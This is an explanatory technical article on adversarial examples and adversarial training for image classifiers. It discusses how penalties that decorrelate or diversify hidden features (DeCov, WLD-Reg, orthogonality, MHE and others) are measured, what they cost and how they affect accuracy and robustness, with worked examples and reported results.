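# Diversifying hidden features in deep networks: effects on adversarial training and robustness

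## What are adversarial examples, adversarial training and hidden features?

A deep neural network that classifies images computes thousands of intermediate quantities, called hidden features, on the way from the pixels to the answer. Many of these features rise and fall together from one image to the next, so a layer with hundreds of outputs may carry far fewer independent pieces of information. A change to the image that a person would not notice is often enough to fool an ordinary network into giving a different answer. Some researchers add a term to the training objective that makes the features differ more from one another, and some of them report that the resulting networks are harder to fool.

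### Layers and hidden features

A network is a stack of layers. In the simplest case a layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds an offset $b$ and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$:

$$h = \varphi(Wx + b)$$

The most common choice of $\varphi$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of $h$ is the output of one unit, and the next layer takes $h$ as its input. The output of a unit in any layer is therefore a function of the original image, and this function is called a hidden feature. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small block of weights at every position. In these networks a feature is a channel, which is a grid of responses to one local pattern. Researchers often average this grid into a single number.

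The penultimate layer is the last one before the output. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network common in robustness experiments, it has 512 features. A final linear map, the classification head, combines them into one score per class (a logit), and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe a classifier this way, as an encoder followed by a head, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The head receives information about the image only through the penultimate features, so an attacker must change them to change the prediction.

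Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output and $y$ is the correct label. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that differs from a normal input $x$ by a small perturbation $\delta$ and that the network misclassifies. "Small" needs a definition, and the usual one caps the change to every input value separately. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write the attacker's problem as

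$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square, with a limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$. Red, green and blue each run from 0 to 255 in every pixel, so the attacker may move each of the 3,072 numbers in an image up or down by at most 8.

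Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test images under a specified attack and perturbation limit. The two can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. However, adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network has a fair chance of fooling a different network trained for the same task. A black-box attacker can therefore build adversarial examples on another network and submit them to the target.

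The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a white-box attack in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

This step would be the best possible perturbation within the limit if the loss were a linear function of the image. Because the loss isn't linear, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. PGD-20 uses twenty such steps.

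AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use to compare defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one that tries to cause any error and one that aims at particular wrong classes; FAB, which also aims at particular classes; and Square, a black-box attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Using a single attack can overstate robustness. In the same paper, a face-recognition network trained with a privacy defence called MID had 88.8% accuracy under Square but 0.9% under the PGD variants.

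A network's accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on its true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, had 85.04% accuracy on clean images, 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD-20 and 44.28% under AutoAttack. A paper that reported only the FGSM result could make this network look almost 13 points more robust than it is under AutoAttack.

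### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking is when gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients are useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist. The loss may be nearly flat around the image, or so jagged that the local slope doesn't indicate where the loss is high a little further away. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in a layer and zeroes the rest, so a tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the gradient jump. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 18.50% under standard AutoAttack, and 7.40% after one extra run of the PGD variant and thirty restarts of Square. It also mentions an attack designed for this defence that reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% on another network of the same type.

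Adversarial examples transferred from a different network can also expose masking. If they work better than a direct white-box attack, the direct attack has probably missed adversarial examples that exist. A defence on RobustBench that adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. The score fell to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples computed on the underlying network.

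This is why evaluating a defence requires adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of how the defence works. Even when gradients are not masked, a standard attack can fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each real class a "dummy" partner and trains the network to assign adversarial examples to it. At test time, the defence reads the dummy class of "cat" as "cat". AutoAttack lowers the score of the true class, so the image moves into the dummy class and the defence still returns the correct answer. DAWA lowers both scores at once, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 58.61% to 29.52%.

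If a penalty on hidden features is applied only during training, the network is an ordinary one at test time, with no unusual component for an attacker to work around. AutoAttack is therefore a more reasonable test for this method than for dummy classes, but passing it doesn't guarantee robustness, because training alone can also produce masked gradients.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far is to train on adversarial examples. Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the usual objective:

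$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each training image that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation changes the weights to lower that loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the solution.

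With the settings that Gonçalves and colleagues use, each training step starts with a batch of 128 labelled images. Ten times, with the weights held fixed, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the total change to 8/255 and the pixels to their valid range. It then trains on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels, computing the gradient with respect to the weights and updating them. The attack starts afresh for the next batch because the update has slightly changed the network.

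Adversarial training with PGD takes about ten times as much compute as normal training, because each step needs ten passes for the attack and one for the update. Single-step adversarial training reduces the compute by replacing PGD with an FGSM-like attack. Another common variant, TRADES, trains on clean and perturbed images together and penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the two. The weight on this penalty controls how much clean accuracy is given up for robustness.

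### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks nearly always lose some accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with published figures for ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The 96 robust networks he could match were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images, and the gap was 7.92 points for the 41 with an exact match. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 for exact matches. These are comparisons between separately trained networks, not controlled experiments. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also had extra training data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

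Much of the recent progress has come from extra data. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training without extra data gives a mid-sized network, WideResNet-34-10, 84.62% clean accuracy and 55.27% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own best network, a vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images and an added term that aligns its features with those of an image generator, reaches 95.13% clean and 72.03% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is a fair benchmark for what was possible in 2026. Its clean accuracy is slightly above that of the undefended network on RobustBench, but this doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy, because an undefended transformer trained with the same 50 million images might well score higher still. A claim that a method improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy usually means compared with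 adversarial training without the method, and clean accuracy is still lower than with ordinary training.

### Two ways in which adversarial training goes wrong

Robust overfitting develops slowly, as robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then declines on the test images, typically after the first cut in the learning rate. Huang and colleagues note that clean accuracy stays stable during this decline, so a researcher who watches only clean accuracy will miss it. Many papers therefore report results for both the best and the last checkpoint. A method that reduces robust overfitting may improve the last checkpoint substantially but the best one hardly at all.

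Catastrophic overfitting is sudden and specific to single-step training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saw accuracy under PGD-10 fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the collapse did not show up in the training loss. In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. After the collapse, the network showed textbook gradient masking, with measured robust accuracy climbing to 86% under a weak three-step PGD attack while the ten-step version defeated the network.

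The risk of catastrophic overfitting grows with the perturbation limit. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast training method that, at a limit of 12/255, ended with 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Researchers have mostly treated catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting and the natural overfitting of ordinary training separately. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that all three involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns. Whether or not that holds, "more stable adversarial training" can mean either a smaller late decline in robustness or no sudden collapse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

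### Generative adversarial networks

"Adversarial learning" can also refer to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which involve no adversarial examples. A GAN consists of two networks, a generator $G$ that turns random numbers $z$ into images and a discriminator $D$ that estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to increase $\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$, so that it better distinguishes real images from generated ones, and updating the generator to make its images harder to distinguish from real ones. The aim is a generator whose output looks like the training data. Both kinds of adversarial learning are min-max problems, but the opponent in a GAN is a second network that learns throughout training, whereas in adversarial training it is a bounded change to one image, computed afresh each time. GAN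 training can also fail in different ways. It may oscillate without settling, or the generator may produce only a few kinds of image, which is called mode collapse. A result about GAN stability is therefore not direct evidence of resistance to perturbed inputs.

### Three things called diversity

Like "adversarial", "diversity" has no settled meaning. It often refers to the features within one layer, which are diverse when they carry different information. If two of the 512 features in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 always rise and fall in proportion, for example, one of them is redundant. A common way to encourage this kind of diversity is decorrelation, which reduces the covariance between features over a batch of images.

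Other papers use "diversity" to mean the distance between classes. They train the network to move the clusters of penultimate features for cats, ships and trucks apart. This can work against diversity between units. Suppose training pulls all images of each class onto a single point and places the ten points as far apart as possible. The classes are then perfectly separated. But ten points span at most nine directions around their mean, so the 512 features must be heavily correlated. Features can also be completely uncorrelated while the classes overlap.

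Diversity can also mean differences between networks, or between branches of one network, whose predictions are combined. The goal is for the networks or branches to make different mistakes, so that an adversarial example for one doesn't transfer to the others. They can differ from one another even if each has many redundant features.

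## How is the diversity of hidden features measured and increased?

Researchers usually measure diversity within a layer through the feature covariance matrix. They run $N$ images through the network and record the $d$ features of one layer for each image. If $h_i^n$ is feature $i$ on image $n$ and $\mu_i$ is the mean of that feature over the images, then

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_i^n-\mu_i)(h_j^n-\mu_j)$$

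In the features' covariance matrix, the diagonal entries are the variances of single features, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two features vary together. Some training penalties push the off-diagonal entries towards zero. Others act on the weights that produce the features, which is simpler to compute but gives a weaker guarantee of diversity.

### Counting the directions in use

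A layer with $d$ features can vary in at most $d$ independent directions. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of $C$ are the variances along one set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. If one feature copies another, their difference never changes, so at least one eigenvalue is zero. In a real network hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, although many may be tiny, so it isn't much use to count the non-zero ones. Researchers use soft counts instead:

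$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad\quad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal $d$ when the variance is spread evenly over all directions, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. Multiplying every feature by the same number changes neither. The participation ratio depends more on the largest eigenvalues and is never higher than the effective rank.

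Take three units and four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit a | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit b | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit c | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Every unit has mean 0 and variance 1. Unit b copies unit a, so their covariance is 1, and unit c has covariance 0 with both:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The participation ratio is $3^2/(2^2+1^2) = 1.8$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares 2/3 and 1/3. That entropy is 0.637, so the effective rank is $e^{0.637}$, or about 1.89. Both measures are slightly below 2 because the two directions in use have unequal variance. If unit b gives (1, −1, −1, 1) instead, all covariances between units become 0, all three eigenvalues become 1, and both measures rise to 3.

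Some papers compute the effective rank from the singular values of the centred feature matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. This gives 1.97 instead of 1.89 in the example with the copy, so effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

### Penalties on activations

The best-known decorrelation penalty is DeCov, which Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, added to the ordinary classification loss. It is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, computed over each training batch:

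$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|C\|_F^2 - \|\mathrm{diag}(C)\|_2^2\right)$$

Here $\|C\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$. Subtracting the diagonal keeps the loss from penalizing the features' variances, which there is no reason to reduce. In the example with the copy, the two off-diagonal entries are both 1, so the loss is 1. With the new unit b, the loss is 0.

When all $d$ features have variance 1, the DeCov loss determines the participation ratio. The squared eigenvalues sum to $\|C\|_F^2$, so the ratio is $d^2/(d + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}})$, which gives $9/5$ in the example. DeCov doesn't make the variances equal, as whitening would, so its loss can be 0 while one direction still dominates. Three uncorrelated features with variances 9, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of only 1.46.

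During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to feature $a$ on image $m$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq a} C_{aj}\,(h_j^m - \mu_j)$$

If feature $j$ correlates positively with $a$ and is unusually high on an image, training pushes $a$ down on that image. Features that are exact copies get identical pushes, so they shrink together and remain copies. Random initial weights normally make features differ at least slightly, and training then shrinks the part they share and increases their difference.

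*WLD-Reg* (Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network can lower the DeCov loss without making its features more diverse, by shrinking all activations and then undoing the change with larger weights in the next layer. In the example with the copy, dividing every activation by ten lowers the loss from 1 to 0.0001, but b is still a copy of a and the participation ratio is still 1.8. A low DeCov loss is therefore poor evidence of diversity unless a scale-free measure also indicates it.

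WLD-Reg, the penalty that Laakom and colleagues propose, also acts on activations, usually those of the penultimate layer. It compares the outputs of units $n$ and $m$ directly on each image $x_j$ and averages the result:

$$s_{nm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(-\gamma\,|h_n(x_j) - h_m(x_j)|\big)$$

The similarity $s_{nm}$ is 1 for identical units and approaches 0 as their outputs move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. The direct variant adds up the similarities of all pairs. The determinant variant collects them in a matrix $S$ and minimises $-\det S$, and the log-determinant variant minimises $-\log\det S$. The determinant is the squared volume spanned by a set of vectors whose inner products are the similarities, so it reflects the whole set of units at once. With $\gamma = 1$, the determinant is 0 in the example with the copy and 0.40 after the replacement. A network could lower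 the WLD-Reg penalty by making activations large without diversifying its units, so WLD-Reg also penalises their squared size.

WLD-Reg and DeCov sometimes differ in which units they treat as redundant. If unit b is the negative of unit a, it carries no new information, and the DeCov loss is 1, the same as for a copy. But with $\gamma = 1$ the WLD-Reg similarity of a and b is only 0.14, against 0.57 for the uncorrelated pair a and c. The direct variant would therefore penalize the pair a and b less than the pair a and c, even though only c adds information to a. This matters less after a ReLU, where one feature can be the negative of another only if both are zero.

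Barlow Twins, a method for learning features from unlabelled images, also decorrelates activations. It alters each image in two random ways that preserve its content, and a network followed by a small projection network turns both versions into lists of $d$ numbers. Shigeto, Shimbo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decorrelated Representations Efficiently Using Fast Fourier Transform*, give the loss as

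$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij}^2$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the correlation over the batch between feature $i$ of one version and feature $j$ of the other. The first term makes each feature respond alike to both versions, and the second decorrelates different features. Shrinking the activations doesn't help, because a correlation has no scale. VICReg, a related method, uses covariances within each version and closes the loophole by penalising any feature whose standard deviation falls below a target. In both methods, users discard the projection network after training, so the features that a classifier later uses are not the ones that the loss decorrelated.

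Covariance penalties detect only linear dependence. If one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs and another is its square, their covariance is 0 even though the first determines the second. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy of Hidden Layers in Deep Learning*, instead use mutual information, which is zero only if the features are independent. They also argue that some dependence is useful, because features that respond together within a class help to identify it. Their penalty is therefore the mutual information among features over all images minus that within each class. They derive it from a bound on generalisation error but drop the bound's other terms, which could rise as the penalty falls. Estimating the penalty requires training two extra networks alongside the classifier, whereas DeCov needs one matrix product.

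### Penalties on weights

The orthogonality penalty acts only on the weights. If each row of $W$ contains the incoming weights of one unit, it is

$$\|WW^\top - I\|_F$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every row has length 1 and all rows are perpendicular. Parseval networks, a defence against adversarial examples, keep weights nearly orthogonal to limit how much a layer can stretch a perturbation, and some GAN penalties also act on the weight matrices.

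Orthogonal weights do not guarantee uncorrelated activations, partly because the inputs to the layer may be correlated. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of $Wx$ is $W\Sigma W^\top$. Orthogonality makes $WW^\top$ diagonal, but $W\Sigma W^\top$ is in general diagonal only if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, or if the rows of $W$ point along the principal components of the inputs. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, and each of two units outputs one of them. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the outputs have a correlation of 0.9.

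The nonlinearity is the other reason. Suppose the input is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, and each unit again reads one coordinate. The units' outputs are uncorrelated before the ReLU. After it, they are (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with a correlation of −1/3. Laakom and colleagues give the nonlinearity as their reason for penalising activations instead of weights, but correlated inputs are enough to cause the problem in a purely linear layer.

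A layer with more units than inputs can't have all its weight vectors perpendicular, because there are too few dimensions. Mutual angular regularisation, which Xie, Deng and Xing (2015), in *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks*, analyse, rewards large angles without requiring right angles. For every pair of units it computes

$$\theta_{ij} = \arccos\left(\frac{|w_i \cdot w_j|}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}\right)$$

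and training maximises the mean of these angles minus $\gamma$ times their variance. The variance term stops a few very similar units from hiding behind a good average. The absolute value makes opposite weight vectors count as identical.

Minimum hyperspherical energy (MHE) treats the weight vectors as charges that repel one another on a sphere. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, scale every vector to length 1, written $\hat w_i$, and minimise

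$$E_s = \sum_{i \neq j} \|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|^{-s}$$

For $s = 1$ in three dimensions, minimizing this energy is the Thomson problem from physics, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons on a sphere. As $s$ grows, the energy depends more on each unit's nearest neighbours. Two units in a plane settle in opposite directions, which makes their outputs perfectly anticorrelated before the nonlinearity. The half-space variant avoids this by adding a virtual opposite $-\hat w_i$ for every unit, so the two units settle at right angles.

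### Computing cost and batch size

The penalties compare every pair of units, so the computation they require grows with the square of the layer's width. In the table, $d$ is the number of units, $N$ the batch size and $k$ the number of weights entering each unit.

| Penalty | Acts on | Operations per update, roughly | Depends on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCov | activations | $Nd^2$ | yes |
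| WLD-Reg, direct | activations | $Nd^2$ | yes |
| WLD-Reg, determinant or log-determinant | activations | $Nd^2 + d^3$ | yes |
| Barlow Twins | activations of the projection network | $Nd^2$ | yes |
| Orthogonality | weights | $kd^2$ | no |
| Mutual angular regularisation | weights | $kd^2$ | no |
| MHE | weights | $kd^2$ | no |

A diversity penalty on a single layer adds little training time. Laakom and colleagues measured increases of 0.29% to 0.49% for the three WLD-Reg variants on ResNet50, which has 2,048 penultimate features. The relative increase should be even smaller in adversarial training if the penalty is used only in the weight update, because generating the attack takes most of the computation. For wide layers, Liu and colleagues suggest computing the MHE on a random subset of units at each step.

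Barlow Twins needs more computation because it often uses a very large number of projected features. With $d = 8{,}192$ features, the correlation matrix has 67 million entries. Shigeto and colleagues replace these entries with sums along wrapped diagonals, which a fast Fourier transform can compute in about $Nd\log d$ operations. This made training a small ResNet-18 at this width 2.2 times as fast. However, positive and negative correlations can cancel within a sum. With $d = 2{,}048$, their method reached 59.64% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 80.12% for Barlow Twins. Shuffling the order of the features at every step raised its accuracy to 79.94%.

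Batch size affects both the penalties and the measures, because a small batch makes independent features look correlated. If 512 independent features each have variance 1, the covariance of two of them in a batch of 128 images would typically differ from 0 by about 0.09. There are 130,816 pairs, so the expected DeCov loss is about 1,000 instead of 0. The covariance matrix has at most 127 non-zero eigenvalues, and the participation ratio is near 100 instead of 512. With 10,000 images, the ratio would be about 487. A participation ratio or effective rank therefore means little unless the number of images is also reported.

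This noise does not necessarily harm training, because successive batches partly average it out. In Shigeto and colleagues' experiments on the full ImageNet, halving the batch from 1,024 to 512 images lowered their method's accuracy only from 73.0% to 72.8%. However, those networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data, much longer than a typical adversarial training run.

### Effects on ordinary accuracy

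These penalties were originally meant to reduce overfitting on clean images, and interest in robustness came later. On CIFAR-100, Cogswell and colleagues observed that using more training data or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, reduced both the gap between training and validation accuracy and the covariance between hidden features. To test whether lower covariance could itself reduce overfitting, they trained networks with DeCov.

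Cogswell and colleagues' most informative experiment used pairs of handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 never appeared with a right digit from 0 to 4, but the test images had no such restriction. A network that learned to use one digit as a clue to the other would do worse at test time. DeCov raised test accuracy on the right digit, which the bias affected more, from 96.75% to 97.99%, and on the left digit from 97.94% to 98.74%. Dropout reached 97.39% on the right digit and 98.45% on the left. The experiment shows that decorrelation helps when the training data contain a false correlation, but the task was designed so that decorrelation would help.

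They also tested ordinary image classification. The CIFAR networks had three convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units, to which they applied DeCov. On ImageNet they used a larger architecture called Network in Network. The gap in the table is training accuracy minus test accuracy (validation accuracy for ImageNet).

| | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test accuracy (%) | 75.24 | 77.45 | 79.72 | 79.75 |
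| CIFAR-10, gap (points) | 24.77 | 21.65 | 9.06 | 8.04 |
| CIFAR-100, test accuracy (%) | 38.52 | 43.55 | 40.34 | 45.10 |
| CIFAR-100, gap (points) | 61.25 | 43.80 | 37.58 | 27.43 |
| ImageNet, validation accuracy (%) | 58.67 | 58.95 | 58.85 | 59.08 |
| ImageNet, gap (points) | 13.01 | 12.37 | 9.48 | 9.20 |

DeCov reduced the gap between training and test accuracy much more than it raised test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell by almost 16 points, but about 11 of those came from lower training accuracy and only 4.5 from higher test accuracy. On ImageNet, nearly all of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training images. A smaller gap can therefore exaggerate the benefit, and the same caution applies to robust overfitting.

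DeCov improved newer networks much less. Laakom and colleagues trained ResNet50 and a ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation and averaged the results over three runs. DeCov reduced the error of ResNet50 from 8.28% to 8.03% and that of the ResNeXt from 6.93% to 6.82%. The best WLD-Reg variants reduced these errors to 7.65% and 6.28%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the error of ResNet50 fell from 33.39% to 32.26% with DeCov and to 31.99% with WLD-Reg. The benefit was larger when 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were corrupted, with the error falling from 19.40% to 17.60% with DeCov and to 16.96% with WLD-Reg.

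On ImageNet, WLD-Reg lowered the error of all four networks tested, for instance from 23.84% to 23.24% for ResNet50 and from 22.42% to 21.75% for a wider version. DeCov lowered the error slightly on three of them but raised it to 22.68% on the wider ResNet50. Four older weight-diversity penalties gave mixed results, and one raised the error of ResNet101 from 22.33% to 23.10%. Every method used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 even though the penalties have very different scales, so the comparison may be unfair to DeCov and the older penalties.

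Liu and colleagues found that weight penalties did help. They tuned the orthogonality penalty before comparing it with MHE. On ImageNet, the error of ResNet-18 fell from 32.95% to 32.61% with the orthogonality penalty and to 32.45% with half-space MHE. On CIFAR-100, half-space MHE reduced the error of a nine-layer network from 28.13% to 25.61%, and that of a network with a quarter as many filters from 47.72% to 35.16%. A network that narrow should have little redundancy to remove, so some of the benefit probably comes from easier optimisation.

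More diversity isn't always better, even for clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues proved upper bounds that show a trade-off for a network with one hidden layer, when the weight vectors of any two of its $m$ units must be at least an angle $\theta$ apart. For ReLU units, the bound on the error due to limited training data depends on $\theta$ through the term $(m-1)\cos\theta + 1$, which falls from $m$ at 0° to 1 at 90°. But the bound on the error of the best network that satisfies the constraint rises with $\theta$, because the constraint excludes some useful networks. The actual errors need not follow these upper bounds. In speech-recognition experiments with 1.1 million examples, however, accuracy peaked at an intermediate penalty weight. For a network with 200 hidden units, it rose from about 41.5% to 45%.

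### Trained networks remain redundant

Even networks that classify well have far more features than many tasks need. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the features in the penultimate layer and trained a new linear classifier on that subset for another data set. They define diffused redundancy as the largest share of features that one can discard at random while keeping, on average, a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy. "Diffused" means that almost any large enough subset reaches that accuracy.

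In a normally trained ResNet50, diffused redundancy was 0.9 on CIFAR-10, meaning that about 205 of the 2,048 features were enough to reach 90% of full accuracy. It was also 0.9 on a set of pet breeds, but 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on a set of 102 kinds of flower, so redundancy depends on the task as well as the network. It also depends on width, since a ResNet50 with only eight penultimate features needed more than 90% of them to match the full layer.

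Diffused redundancy differs from correlation. A high value doesn't prove that features duplicate one another, because a classifier can lose much of its evidence and still give the right answer as long as the correct class keeps the highest score. But Nanda and colleagues found that a random subset containing more than about 20% of the features performed about as well as the same number of top principal components, so such a subset captures most of the useful variation in the layer.

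They then trained ResNet50 with DeCov, and separately with dropout at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected both methods to increase diffused redundancy by forcing the network to spread similar information over different parts of the layer. Neither had much effect. They used a single DeCov weight, 0.0001, so a stronger penalty might have made a difference. Still, adding DeCov to the loss does not guarantee that the layer will be less redundant by other measures.

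Adversarial training increased the redundancy. A ResNet50 trained to resist perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3 kept most of its accuracy with far fewer features than the normal one. Nanda and colleagues also measured how similar the representations in random subsets of features were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random tenths of the robust network's features had a similarity of about 0.8, a level that the normal network reached only with subsets twice as large. A ResNet50 trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value was generally less redundant than the one trained against the Euclidean limit. These results show that a network can become more robust while its features become more redundant, but they don't show that redundancy causes robustness. Adversarial training may simply discard fragile features and leave fewer distinct ones.

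## Why might spread-out features resist small perturbations, and can they be spread too far?

A classifier that combines several independent pieces of evidence should be harder to fool than one that relies on a single piece. But a network can also diversify its features by amplifying faint details of the image, which an attacker can alter with very small changes. The theoretical arguments for and against diversity differ mainly in their assumptions about how much signal the extra features carry. The robust ResNet50 has redundant features, which is some evidence against the idea that diversity protects a network.

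### What another feature adds to a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes is the easiest case to work out. The calculation uses elementary geometry and isn't taken from the literature. Suppose feature $i$ measures the image $x$ along a direction $u_i$, giving the signal $s_i = u_i \cdot x$, and the directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The classifier multiplies each signal by a readout weight $v_i$, adds the results, and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative.

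In effect, the classifier reads the image along the single direction $w = \sum_i v_i u_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so the most efficient attack moves the image along $w$. It reaches the decision boundary, where the score is 0, after a distance of

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i v_i s_i\right|}{\|v\|}$$

because $w$ has the same length as $v$ when the directions are perpendicular. A copied feature breaks that condition, so its row in the table uses the length of $w$ directly.

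| Features | Score | Length of $w$ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature with signal 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus an exact copy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, plus a perpendicular feature with signal 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| The same, plus a perpendicular feature with signal 0.1, equal weights | 1.1 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus a perpendicular feature with signal 0.1, weights 1 and 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

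The copy doubles the score, but it also doubles the effect of any perturbation to the image. It would help against random noise that arose separately in each unit, because the noise would partly average out. An attacker's change to the image shifts both copies in the same way, so its effect does not average out.

A new feature helps if it has enough signal or the readout weights it appropriately. With equal weights, a second feature increases the distance only if its signal is more than 0.41 times the first's. The best readout weights each feature in proportion to its signal, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$. A weak feature then does no harm but adds almost nothing.

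These distances are Euclidean, but most robustness experiments limit the change to each pixel value. The relevant distance is then the score divided by the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. If two equally strong features read separate sets of pixels in the same way, adding the second doubles both the score and the sum, so the distance stays the same. If the sets overlap, the gain can be larger than in the Euclidean case. For example, with two pixels and the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, adding the second feature raises the distance from 0.71 to 1.41.

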